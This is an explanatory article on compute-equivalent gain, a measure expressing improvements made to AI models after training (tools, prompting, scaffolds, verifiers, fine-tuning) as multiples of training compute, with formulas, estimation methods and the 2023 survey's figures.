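# Compute-equivalent gain: measuring improvements made after training in units of training compute

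## Training compute and improvements made after training

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures how much a technique improves an artificial intelligence model after its main training has ended. It expresses the improvement as a multiple of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a new way of prompting raises a model's test score as much as using five times the training compute would, the prompting method has a CEG of 5 on that test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and estimated it for more than a dozen techniques published by other researchers.

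Compute-equivalent gain matters for policy because some rules and proposals single out models by their training compute. Improvements made after training can make a model considerably more capable while adding little to that compute, so a model can stay below a rule's threshold and still gain the abilities that worried the people who set it.

### Compute and the stages of training

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a network of simple arithmetic units. The strengths of the connections between units are adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. The *International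 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that "compute" can also mean the speed of a chip or the chips themselves. Published figures therefore need careful reading.

The first and traditionally largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple way to estimate the compute this takes. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained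 on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much. It also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Pre-training produces what the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings of the model's replies. Post-training covers everything done to the model after pre-training, short of training a new one.

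Running the finished model, called inference, requires only the prediction part of the work done in training, about two operations per parameter for each token. A 1,000-token answer from a model of GPT-3's size therefore takes about a billionth of the compute that trained it. But a company that serves millions of users generates many such answers, and a technique that has the model write a hundred answers instead of one multiplies the inference compute by a hundred.

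### Why scores rise with compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. When they divided a compute budget in the best way they could find, loss followed a power law, proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%. The trend held over eight orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 million).

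Loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly writes the general form with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is the floor, A is a constant and α determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor as compute increases. Multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP achieves the same proportional cut as going from 10²³ to 10²⁴, although the second step takes ten times as much extra compute. This is why compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale and the CEG is stated as a ratio. The law is empirical, so it describes only the range over which it has been measured, and the slope can differ between training set-ups.

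People who use models care less about loss than about what the models can do. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, MATH consists of mathematics problems, and MMLU consists of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. A benchmark score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it tends to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, flat at first, then steep, then flat again near the top.

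*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted a curve of this kind to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ten times more training compute raised the log-odds of the score (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by 0.79. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, a score of 10% to about 20%, and a score of 90% to only about 95%.

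Models follow the curve more closely within a single family, where the developer changes the scale and keeps the recipe, than across families. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combined several benchmarks into one measure of ability and found that it rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explained more than 90% of the variation within each family. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, compute explained only 32% of the differences among all 809 models. Even among models from the same developer, after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Compute still accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where compute budgets had grown about 5,000-fold. Estimates of how much more compute a score would have taken are therefore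 reasonably firm only for a stated family of models, and Davidson and colleagues define the CEG relative to one.

### Spending compute well

The answer also depends on how well the developer used the compute. The same amount can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier experiments' use of the same training schedule for runs of every length, which had made training on less data look worse than it was.

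They then tested the prediction at full scale. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute budget, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks, by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU. All of the improvement came from dividing the compute differently between model size and training data. A model is compute-optimal when its mix of size and data gives the best result for the compute used. The usual rule of thumb after Chinchilla is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

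Many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, small models are cheap to run afterwards. A model's training compute can therefore exceed what a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same level of ability. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues specify compute-optimal models in their definition, though the models they had to work with were often not compute-optimal.

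### Five ways to improve a finished model

Davidson and colleagues use the term post-training enhancement for a technique that improves a model after pre-training, and sort these techniques into five kinds.

Some improvements made after training give the model tools. Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a language model with 6.7 billion parameters to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, so that it can look up a fact or calculate a sum when it would otherwise have to guess. Prompting techniques change only the text given to the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user includes a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model then writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

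A scaffold is a program around the model that organises its work. AutoGPT, which attracted much attention in spring 2023, repeatedly prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 to split a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them in a memory and carry them out, with access to the internet. Without such a loop, a language model takes in one piece of text, produces another and stops.

Another approach is to have the model attempt a problem many times and then choose among the attempts. The simplest method is a majority vote. If fifty attempts give the answer 5 and twenty give the answer 4, the system submits 5. A more elaborate method uses a second model, called a verifier, to rate each attempt.

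The last kind improves the data for fine-tuning. Standard text cleaning tends to strip out the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning. Google researchers kept them in when cleaning 118 gigabytes of scientific material, then fine-tuned the language model PaLM on it. The resulting model, Minerva, was much better at mathematics than PaLM.

The categories overlap, and agents such as AutoGPT combine several of them. Prompts and scaffolds add nothing to training compute but can make each use of the model take many times more compute. Tools and better data usually require some fine-tuning, which in the 2023 survey typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

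That last figure reflects the period in which it was estimated. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes 2018–2023 as the era of scaling up pre-training, which grew by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Since then, developers have put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a pre-trained model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes recent progress increasingly to post-training and to compute at the time of use. An extreme case is Composer 2.5, a programming model that Cursor, a maker of coding software, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says 85% of Composer's compute went into the additional training. Most prompts, votes and scaffolds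 still take little compute to set up, but other improvements made after pre-training can now take a lot of training compute.

### Why a common unit

Davidson and colleagues imagine one technique that adds 10 percentage points on MATH, another that adds 10 points on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a third that lowers a model's perplexity (another way of expressing loss) by 10%. These figures don't show which technique achieved most. The third is in a different unit, and even the first two aren't comparable, since they come from different tests.

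Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a formula that makes the trouble easy to see. They model a score as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C now stands for the model's capability, D for the benchmark's difficulty, α for the benchmark's steepness, and σ for the S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Around that point, a benchmark that is twice as steep turns the same advance in capability into twice as many percentage points. Far from it, an advance hardly registers. GPT-2 was substantially more capable than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Guessing distorts the scale further, since a test with four options per question hands out 25% for nothing.

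Even within a single benchmark, the compute needed to gain a percentage point depends on the starting score. On the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, going from 90% to 95% on MMLU-Pro takes as much extra compute as going from 50% to 69%.

Training compute can serve as a common unit for measuring improvements because it is related to performance on nearly all of these benchmarks. One can plot score against compute for ordinary models (the baseline curve), find the improved model's score on that curve, and read off how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach it. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates describes a better method as shifting the whole curve to the left, so that every level of ability takes less compute to reach. The vertical distance between the two curves is the gain in percentage points, which is specific to the benchmark, while the horizontal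 distance is a factor of compute, which is the same unit for every benchmark.

Other common units are possible. Ho and colleagues used their formula to place 179 models on a single scale of capability without reference to compute, and that scale may well be better for ranking models. But its units mean little by themselves. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a score of 3 would mean. A fivefold increase in training compute is easier to interpret, because a developer could buy it at a price one can estimate.

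More pre-training tends to raise a model's scores on nearly everything, while most enhancements help with a narrower range of tasks. Learning to use a calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic and little else. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 on one benchmark is therefore not necessarily worth five times the training compute overall, and Davidson and colleagues offer the figure only as a rough guide to how much a technique matters.

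## How the gain is defined and calculated

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps. Measure the benchmark score of a model trained with compute C. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute and improved by the enhancement. Estimate C′, the training compute that an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced model's score. Then divide:

CEG = C′ / C

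Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a test, and a new prompt raises the score to 55%. If the model would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training to score 55% without the prompt, the prompt has a gain of 5. A gain of 1 means the technique made no difference, and a gain below 1 normally means it lowered the score.

C and C′ both assume compute-optimal training, because a poor split between model size and data would change the baseline for reasons unrelated to the enhancement. The extra compute must also go into general pre-training. Using it to train on practice problems for the test would be fine-tuning, which is itself an enhancement, so the calculation would compare one enhancement with another.

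The same definition can be written with curves. Let f(C) be the baseline curve, which gives the plain model's score at each amount of compute, and let g(C) be the curve for enhanced models. C′ is the compute at which f reaches the score g(C), so

CEG at C = f⁻¹(g(C)) / C

where f⁻¹ reads the baseline curve backwards, from a score to the compute that produces it. If the baseline is a straight line against the logarithm of compute and rises by b percentage points for each tenfold increase, an enhancement that adds Δ points has a gain of

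CEG = 10^(Δ/b)

If the baseline score rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement worth 10 points has a gain of 10, and one worth 20 points has a gain of 100. If the baseline rises only 5 points, the 10-point enhancement has a gain of 100. The gain therefore depends as much on the slope of the baseline as on the enhancement, and it can be very large when the baseline is nearly flat.

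### Estimating C′ from published scores

C′ is hard to determine because usually nobody has trained a plain model that exactly matches the enhanced one. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so they estimated C′ from scores in other researchers' papers, using whichever of three methods the data allowed.

The paper's most common method gives a lower bound. If a small enhanced model outscores a larger plain one, and scores rise with compute, then C′ must be more than the larger model's training compute. The true gain is therefore greater than the larger model's training compute divided by the smaller one's.

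Toolformer, the model fine-tuned to use a calculator and other tools, shows how this works. It started from the open model GPT-J, whose pre-training took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. On three sets of arithmetic word problems, according to the results in *Toolformer* (2023), the small model with tools scored 40%, 29% and 44%, against 14%, 10% and 20% for GPT-3. It also beat GPT-3 at completing factual statements and at working out dates. For these tasks, then,

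CEG > 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20

On general question answering, Toolformer scored below GPT-3 but above OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta. Training OPT took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain on this task is at least 7. A translation tool did not significantly improve performance on multilingual questions, so the gain there is about 1.

A lower bound of this kind doesn't show by how much a model beat the one it is compared with. Toolformer's developers also tested the fine-tuned model with its tools switched off. On ASDiv, one of the arithmetic sets, it still scored 14.8%, just above GPT-3's 14.0%. The calculation gives "more than 20" with or without the calculator, although the calculator raised the score from 14.8% to 40.4%. The developers suspect that fine-tuning on many worked examples of tool calls had improved the model's own arithmetic. Part of the apparent gain from tools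 on this test is therefore a gain from fine-tuning.

The models also come from different families. OPT used about seven times as much training compute as GPT-J but scored slightly lower than plain GPT-J on all three arithmetic sets, so these models don't lie on a single baseline curve. Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer as one of two cases in which they had to compare across families.

The other is Orca, which also illustrates how Davidson and colleagues handle near matches. If the enhanced model scores about the same as a larger plain model, or falls short by little compared with the usual effect of scale, they divide the larger model's training compute by the enhanced model's to get a rough estimate of the gain. Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. Its training took about 8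 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training compute, so they assumed it was between 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4 to 24 times as much as Orca's, and took the geometric midpoint of about 10. The guess about ChatGPT's compute adds more uncertainty to this estimate than the small difference in scores.

If neither kind of pair exists, one can fit a curve to the plain models' scores and read C′ from it. Davidson and colleagues say this requires plain models at three or more scales and a simple curve that fits them well, but one of their estimates, for verifiers trained on step-by-step feedback, uses only two scales.

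*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to train verifiers to rate solutions to mathematics problems. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learns whether each solution as a whole is right. Under process supervision, it learns whether each step is right, and rates a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. With small models, outcome supervision solved 52% of the problems, and process supervision solved about 8 percentage points more.

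No plain model had a score near 60%. But Lightman and colleagues had also fine-tuned verifiers from GPT-4, which had roughly 200 times the pre-training compute of the small models, and outcome supervision at that scale solved 72%. A 200-fold increase in compute was therefore worth 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are worth 8/20 of that increase on the logarithmic scale:

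CEG ≈ 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Each percentage point of improvement multiplies the gain by about 1.3, so an improvement of 6 points would have given a gain of about 5, and an improvement of 10 points a gain of 14. Two data points are also too few to tell whether the line is straight. These two differ in more than compute, because the small outcome verifier learned from labels supplied by the large process-trained verifier, while the large outcome verifier learned from automatic checks of the final answer. The gain is best read as "several times", as are most figures obtained this way.

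### Which pairs count

A paper that tests an enhancement on five benchmarks and four model sizes offers many comparisons, and the choice among them can change the result considerably. Davidson and colleagues give rules for choosing in an appendix. For each benchmark, they find every pair in which the plain model used more training compute than the enhanced one. Where possible, they use pairs in which the enhanced model also scores higher and both models share an architecture and training method. They then keep the highest ratio of training compute.

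Keeping the highest of several true lower bounds on a single quantity is correct, because the highest is the most informative. On one collection of web text, a 172-million-parameter model that could look up similar passages predicted text better than a plain model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a 425-million-parameter version beat a plain model with 7.5 billion. All four models had trained on the same number of tokens, so the first comparison implies a gain of more than 8 and the second a gain of more than 17. But if the gain varies with model size, keeping the highest means reporting the gain at the size where the technique looks best. Rough estimates can err in either direction, so keeping the highest also tends to keep the largest upward error.

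Davidson and colleagues describe exceptions in the appendix. When a paper has several plain baselines, they use the strongest, which lowers the estimate. They drop pairs that mix in other enhancements. When a paper reports results for several sizes of fine-tuning dataset, they use the largest because they consider more capable models to be of more interest. This choice tends to raise the estimate. If different settings would give the same gain, they pick one arbitrarily.

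They also exclude benchmarks scored by a language model and those that measure fairness, alignment or safety. They sometimes report only the remaining tasks that they consider most representative. This procedure is easier to repeat than an informal choice of examples, but it still leaves room for judgement.

### Compute to match and compute saved

One can turn the question round and ask how much less compute an enhanced model would need to do as well as the plain one. Davidson and colleagues call this an equally valid definition. In terms of the two curves, it is

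compute saved at C = C / g⁻¹(f(C))

An example shows how far this can differ from the original definition. Suppose the plain model scores 20 × log₁₀(C) and the enhanced model scores 30 × log₁₀(C), where C is training compute in arbitrary units. At C = 10, they score 20 and 30. The plain model would need 10^1.5, or about 31.6 units, to score 30, so the gain measured by the compute needed to match the enhanced model is 3.2. The enhanced model would need only 10^(2/3), or about 4.6 units, to score 20, so the gain measured by compute saved is 2.2.

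| Compute C | Plain score | Enhanced score | Compute to match, C′/C | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 90 | 31.6 | 10 |

The 10 in both of the last columns comes from the same two models, an enhanced one trained with 100 units of compute and a plain one trained with 1,000, which both score 60. The original definition lists their ratio under the enhanced model's compute, and the alternative lists it under the plain model's. Similarly, Toolformer's bound of 20 can be read as compute to match at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP or as compute saved at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If a gain is quoted without a scale, the reader can't tell which of the two measures is meant.

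The choice of definition makes no difference when the enhancement multiplies effective compute by the same factor k at every scale. In that case g(C) = f(kC), the curves are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis, and both definitions give k. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes this case for two network designs whose losses approach the same floor with the same exponent. The ratio of the compute they need is the same at every level of loss, even though the difference between their losses shrinks toward zero as compute grows. In the paper's experiments, the ratio was between 1.13 and 1.29, with no trend across four scales.

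Curves with different exponents behave more like the ones in the table. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the gain as a function of compute and call its value at one point a "multiplier". They use the compute-saved definition, so if the gain at C is f(C), the new method achieves with C/f(C) what the old one achieves with C. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM and found a multiplier of 7.9 at one level of loss and 29 at a lower one.

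Where a method's performance levels off, the gain may be undefined under one definition but not the other. If plain models never get beyond 50% and the enhanced model scores 70%, no amount of training compute would let a plain model match it, so C′ doesn't exist. The other definition, which uses the smallest enhanced model that scores 50%, still gives a finite answer.

Recent papers use both conventions. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way of encoding the positions of words, calculates how much more compute the standard method would need to reach the new method's loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does the same for optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) instead measures compute saved, by taking the ratio at the loss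 that a standard Transformer reaches with a given budget. Its best design had a multiplier of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP.

Even with good data, the calculated gain depends on how one draws the baseline. Many researchers join their measured points with straight lines. A loss curve that flattens towards a floor lies below any straight line between two of its points, so the line overstates both the compute needed to reach a given loss and the gain. The error grows with the distance between the points.

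### What the enhancement costs

C′/C does not measure how much compute the enhancement itself requires. Davidson and colleagues separately record the compute for any fine-tuning, as a share of pre-training compute, and the inference compute, as a multiple of what the model used without the enhancement.

Toolformer was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues put its inference compute at 1 times the original model's, meaning no increase.

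By contrast, an earlier OpenAI experiment with verifiers added little training compute but much more inference compute. A model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy, the verifier, rated them. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems. At about 200 tokens per solution, that is 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pre-training. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times the inference compute of writing one. The gain exceeded 26, because a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one.

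Neither compute figure includes human work. Fine-tuning the process-trained verifiers took only about 0.001% of pre-training compute, but it used 800,000 labels that people had given to individual steps. At five seconds a label, the labeling would take more than 1,100 hours.

If fine-tuning costs a share s of the original training compute, the enhanced model has used (1 + s) × C in all, and the gain net of training cost is

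net gain = CEG / (1 + s)

At 0.1% the correction is negligible. At 10%, the highest share in the 2023 survey, a gain of 5 becomes 4.5. The correction matters much more for recent models. Cursor's Composer 2.5, with 85% of its compute in additional training, has an s of about 5.7, so that training would need a gain of nearly 7 to match what the same compute could have achieved in pre-training.

Inference costs depend on how much people use the model. Suppose they ask it Q questions. Let i be the compute the small model needs for a plain answer, m the multiple that the enhancement adds, and i′ the compute the larger plain model needs for an answer. A gain net of all these costs would be

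net gain = (C′ + Q × i′) / ((1 + s) × C + Q × m × i)

In the OpenAI experiment, using the small model saved about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Each question took about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more than the large model would have used, assuming answers of 200 tokens. The small model with its verifier therefore uses less compute overall until it has answered about 650 million questions. A company that serves the public could pass that number. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer would ask far fewer questions, so the uncorrected gain is the better measure for that user.

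Studies of pre-training methods often avoid the problem by counting the method's own compute from the start. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports a multiplier of this kind for a modified Transformer. The highest multiplier was 1.91, which means the modification saved nearly half the compute (1 − 1/1.91 ≈ 0.48). When there was little distinct text to train on, the multiplier fell below 1 because the modification used more compute than it saved.

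### Intrinsic performance, effective compute and pre-training gains

The idea of using compute as a score predates the CEG. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used it in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* because points in a video game don't rise smoothly with training. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a player gets one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. They therefore replaced an agent's points with its intrinsic performance, the least compute any model in a given family needs to earn the same points.

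Intrinsic performance is an amount of compute, and the CEG is the ratio of two such amounts, the enhanced model's intrinsic performance C′ and the plain model's C, both measured against the plain family. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that intrinsic performance is unsuited to predicting how well an agent will play, because for the most efficient agents it by definition equals the compute spent. The study predicted play with a variant of Elo, the chess rating system, instead. A CEG of 5 likewise gives a predicted score only when combined with the baseline curve.

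Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, relative to a reference method. If a new method is five times as efficient as the reference, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates effective compute by multiplying effective parameters by effective data, assuming that better methods make each parameter and each training token worth more every year. The growth rates of the two parts add, so if methods alone doubled each part every 18 months, effective compute would double every nine months. Fitting this formula to about 180 models gave a central estimate of one doubling every 8.4 months.

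That estimate covers only pre-training, and Epoch AI, where most of the researchers worked, says it leaves out gains from post-training enhancements. Others include these gains by multiplying them with the gains from pre-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at between 100,000-fold and a million-fold, and at nearer ten million-fold with post-training enhancements. Multiplying in this way treats gains measured on particular tests as if they applied to everything the model does.

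Some economic work uses "effective compute" in an unrelated sense. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses it for the amount of AI research that a stock of chips can supply by using inference compute to run existing models, measured in equivalent human researchers.

Researchers also use the term "compute-equivalent gain" outside post-training. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, apply it to pre-training algorithms, dividing a baseline model's compute by that of a more efficient model with equal performance. In their experiments, equal performance meant equal loss. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. Josephson adds that the team didn't measure what the models could do or study techniques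 applied at inference, such as chain-of-thought prompting.

Loss is a useful measure because it follows a smoother curve than most benchmark scores and isn't capped at 100%. But Gundlach and colleagues caution that it is difficult to compare across datasets because it depends on the test text and on how the model divides that text into tokens.

Loss can also miss the benefit of a post-training enhancement entirely. Toolformer, a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, predicted ordinary Wikipedia text slightly worse than GPT-J did, with a perplexity of 10.3 against 9.9. Its developers measured this with the tools switched off because the calculation was intractable with them on. The enhancement's gain was therefore below 1 when measured by loss on that text. But with its calculator switched on, Toolformer scored 44% on one set of arithmetic problems, against 10% for GPT-J.

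## The 2023 estimates for tools, prompts, sampling and fine-tuning

The range usually quoted for improvements made after training, 5x to 30x, comes from a single survey, which Davidson and colleagues posted on 12 December 2023. It draws on experiments that other teams published between 2020 and 2023, with models such as GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4. Its summary table has 16 entries, but two scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, have no CEG because there was too little data to calculate one. The table below gives the other 14, with some results for individual benchmarks added from the body of the survey. It shows the one-time compute for fine-tuning as a share of pre-training compute, and inference compute as a multiple of the unenhanced model's.

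| Technique | Benchmark | CEG | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Facts, arithmetic, dates | > 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| | Multilingual questions | about 1 | | |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Long-form questions | > 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Text retrieval | Wikitext103 | > 43 | < 3.3% | < 1.1 |
| | C4 | 8 to 17 | | |
| | Curation Corpus, LAMBADA | almost none | | |
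| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE | > 26 | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| | PhysicalQA, CoQA | about 2 | | |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Word problems, sports questions | about 9 | 0 | up to 10 |
| | Joining letters | > 67 | | |
| LATS (an agent) | Short programming tasks | > 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Verifier | Word problems | > 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Verifier trained on each step | Mathematics problems | about 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
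| AlphaCode's six techniques | Programming contests | about 6 | 0.45% | < 2 |
| Minerva (fine-tuning) | MATH, OCWCourses | > 67 | 10% | 1 |
| | GSM8K, MMLU-STEM | about 5 | | |
| Minerva with majority vote | MATH, OCWCourses | > 2,000 | 10% | > 64 |
| | GSM8K, MMLU-STEM | > 6 | | > 16 |
| Orca (learning from a larger model) | Range of tests | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Puzzles written by the model itself | Programming puzzles | > 22 | 0.04% | 1 |
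| InstructGPT | Raters' preference | > 3,900 | 0.31% | 1 |
| | Three language tests | > 130 | | |
| | Many other language tests | none | | |

Most of the figures are lower bounds, and several depend more on which models a team had than on the technique. Retrieval's 43, the two 67s, the 22 for self-written puzzles and InstructGPT's 130 are each the ratio between the largest and smallest models in the experiment. In each case, the smallest model with the technique beat the largest without it. A wider range of models might have produced a higher bound, so the difference between 22 and 67 is not evidence that one technique works better than another.

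Fine-tuning took no more than about 1% of pre-training compute, except for retrieval, Minerva and Orca. Inference compute varied much more. Half of the entries showed no increase, while the verifier used 200 times as much. Davidson and colleagues observe that techniques with larger gains tend to require more compute for either fine-tuning or inference.

A technique without an estimate may still have improved results substantially. Parsel has a model split a programming problem into small functions, write several versions of each and search for a combination that passes the tests. Parsel solved 25.5% of the problems on a benchmark where earlier systems had solved at most 14.5%.

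### Web browsing and text retrieval

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and read pages before answering. Its developers collected 6,209 demonstrations of people using a browser to answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuning used 10 to 25 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in pre-training.

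The gain of 13 comes from an odd comparison in which every model already had the browser. Fine-tuning on eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from a model with 13 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. All GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and 175/13 is about 13. The figure therefore measures the value of the extra demonstrations, not the browser's contribution. The inference cost is 1 because the models on both sides of the comparison read web pages, which requires processing far more text than answering directly.

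Davidson and colleagues also give a much larger figure for WebGPT, with plain GPT-3 as the baseline. OpenAI trained a reward model on 21,548 human comparisons between pairs of WebGPT's answers, to predict which answer people would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and submits the one that the reward model rates highest. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a 760-million-parameter WebGPT with best-of-n beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, both on the share of answers that were true and on the share that were true and informative. Training GPT-3 took about 220 times as much compute, so the gain exceeds 220. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the browser, the demonstrations or the sampling.

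Retrieval gives a model access to stored text without browsing. DeepMind's RETRO searches a database of short passages for those that most resemble the text so far, and the model uses them to predict what comes next. DeepMind trained some models this way from scratch, but the survey covers the version that adds retrieval to a finished model. This took further training on 3% of the original data and enlarged the model by less than 10%, so it used under 3.3% of the original training compute.

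The benefit of retrieval depended heavily on the text. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, every model with retrieval beat every model without it. The smallest model with retrieval had 172 million parameters and the largest without it had 7.5 billion, which gives the bound of 43. On C4, a collection of web pages, the gains were 8 and 17. Retrieval made almost no difference on Curation Corpus, which contains news articles and summaries, or on LAMBADA, where the model has to guess the last word of a passage. This is probably because a database helps most when it contains text similar to what the model is predicting, and the web has many copies of Wikipedia articles.

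### Worked examples and written-out reasoning

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 showed that a large model can learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Smaller models gained little from the examples.

On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with one example outscored the 175-billion-parameter model with none, so the gain is more than 26. The gain was only about 2 on PhysicalQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, and on CoQA, which consists of series of questions about passages. On both, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with several examples beat a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model also had one example on PhysicalQA, which makes that baseline stricter.

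The large figure for SuperGLUE is probably partly due to the form of the test. A model that has only learned to continue text may not recognise what kind of answer a bare question calls for. One example in the prompt shows it, whereas extra pre-training teaches it very indirectly. Examples also lengthen the prompt the model has to process, which raised inference compute between 5-fold and 50-fold in the three cases that Davidson and colleagues examined.

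Chain-of-thought prompting adds the reasoning to the solved examples in a prompt. Google researchers tested it on PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on 780 billion tokens. On GSM8K and MAWPS, two sets of mathematical word problems, it improved the 62-billion-parameter model's score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did. The larger model took about 9 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 9. The gain was the same on a commonsense test about sport and smaller on other tests of mathematics and common sense.

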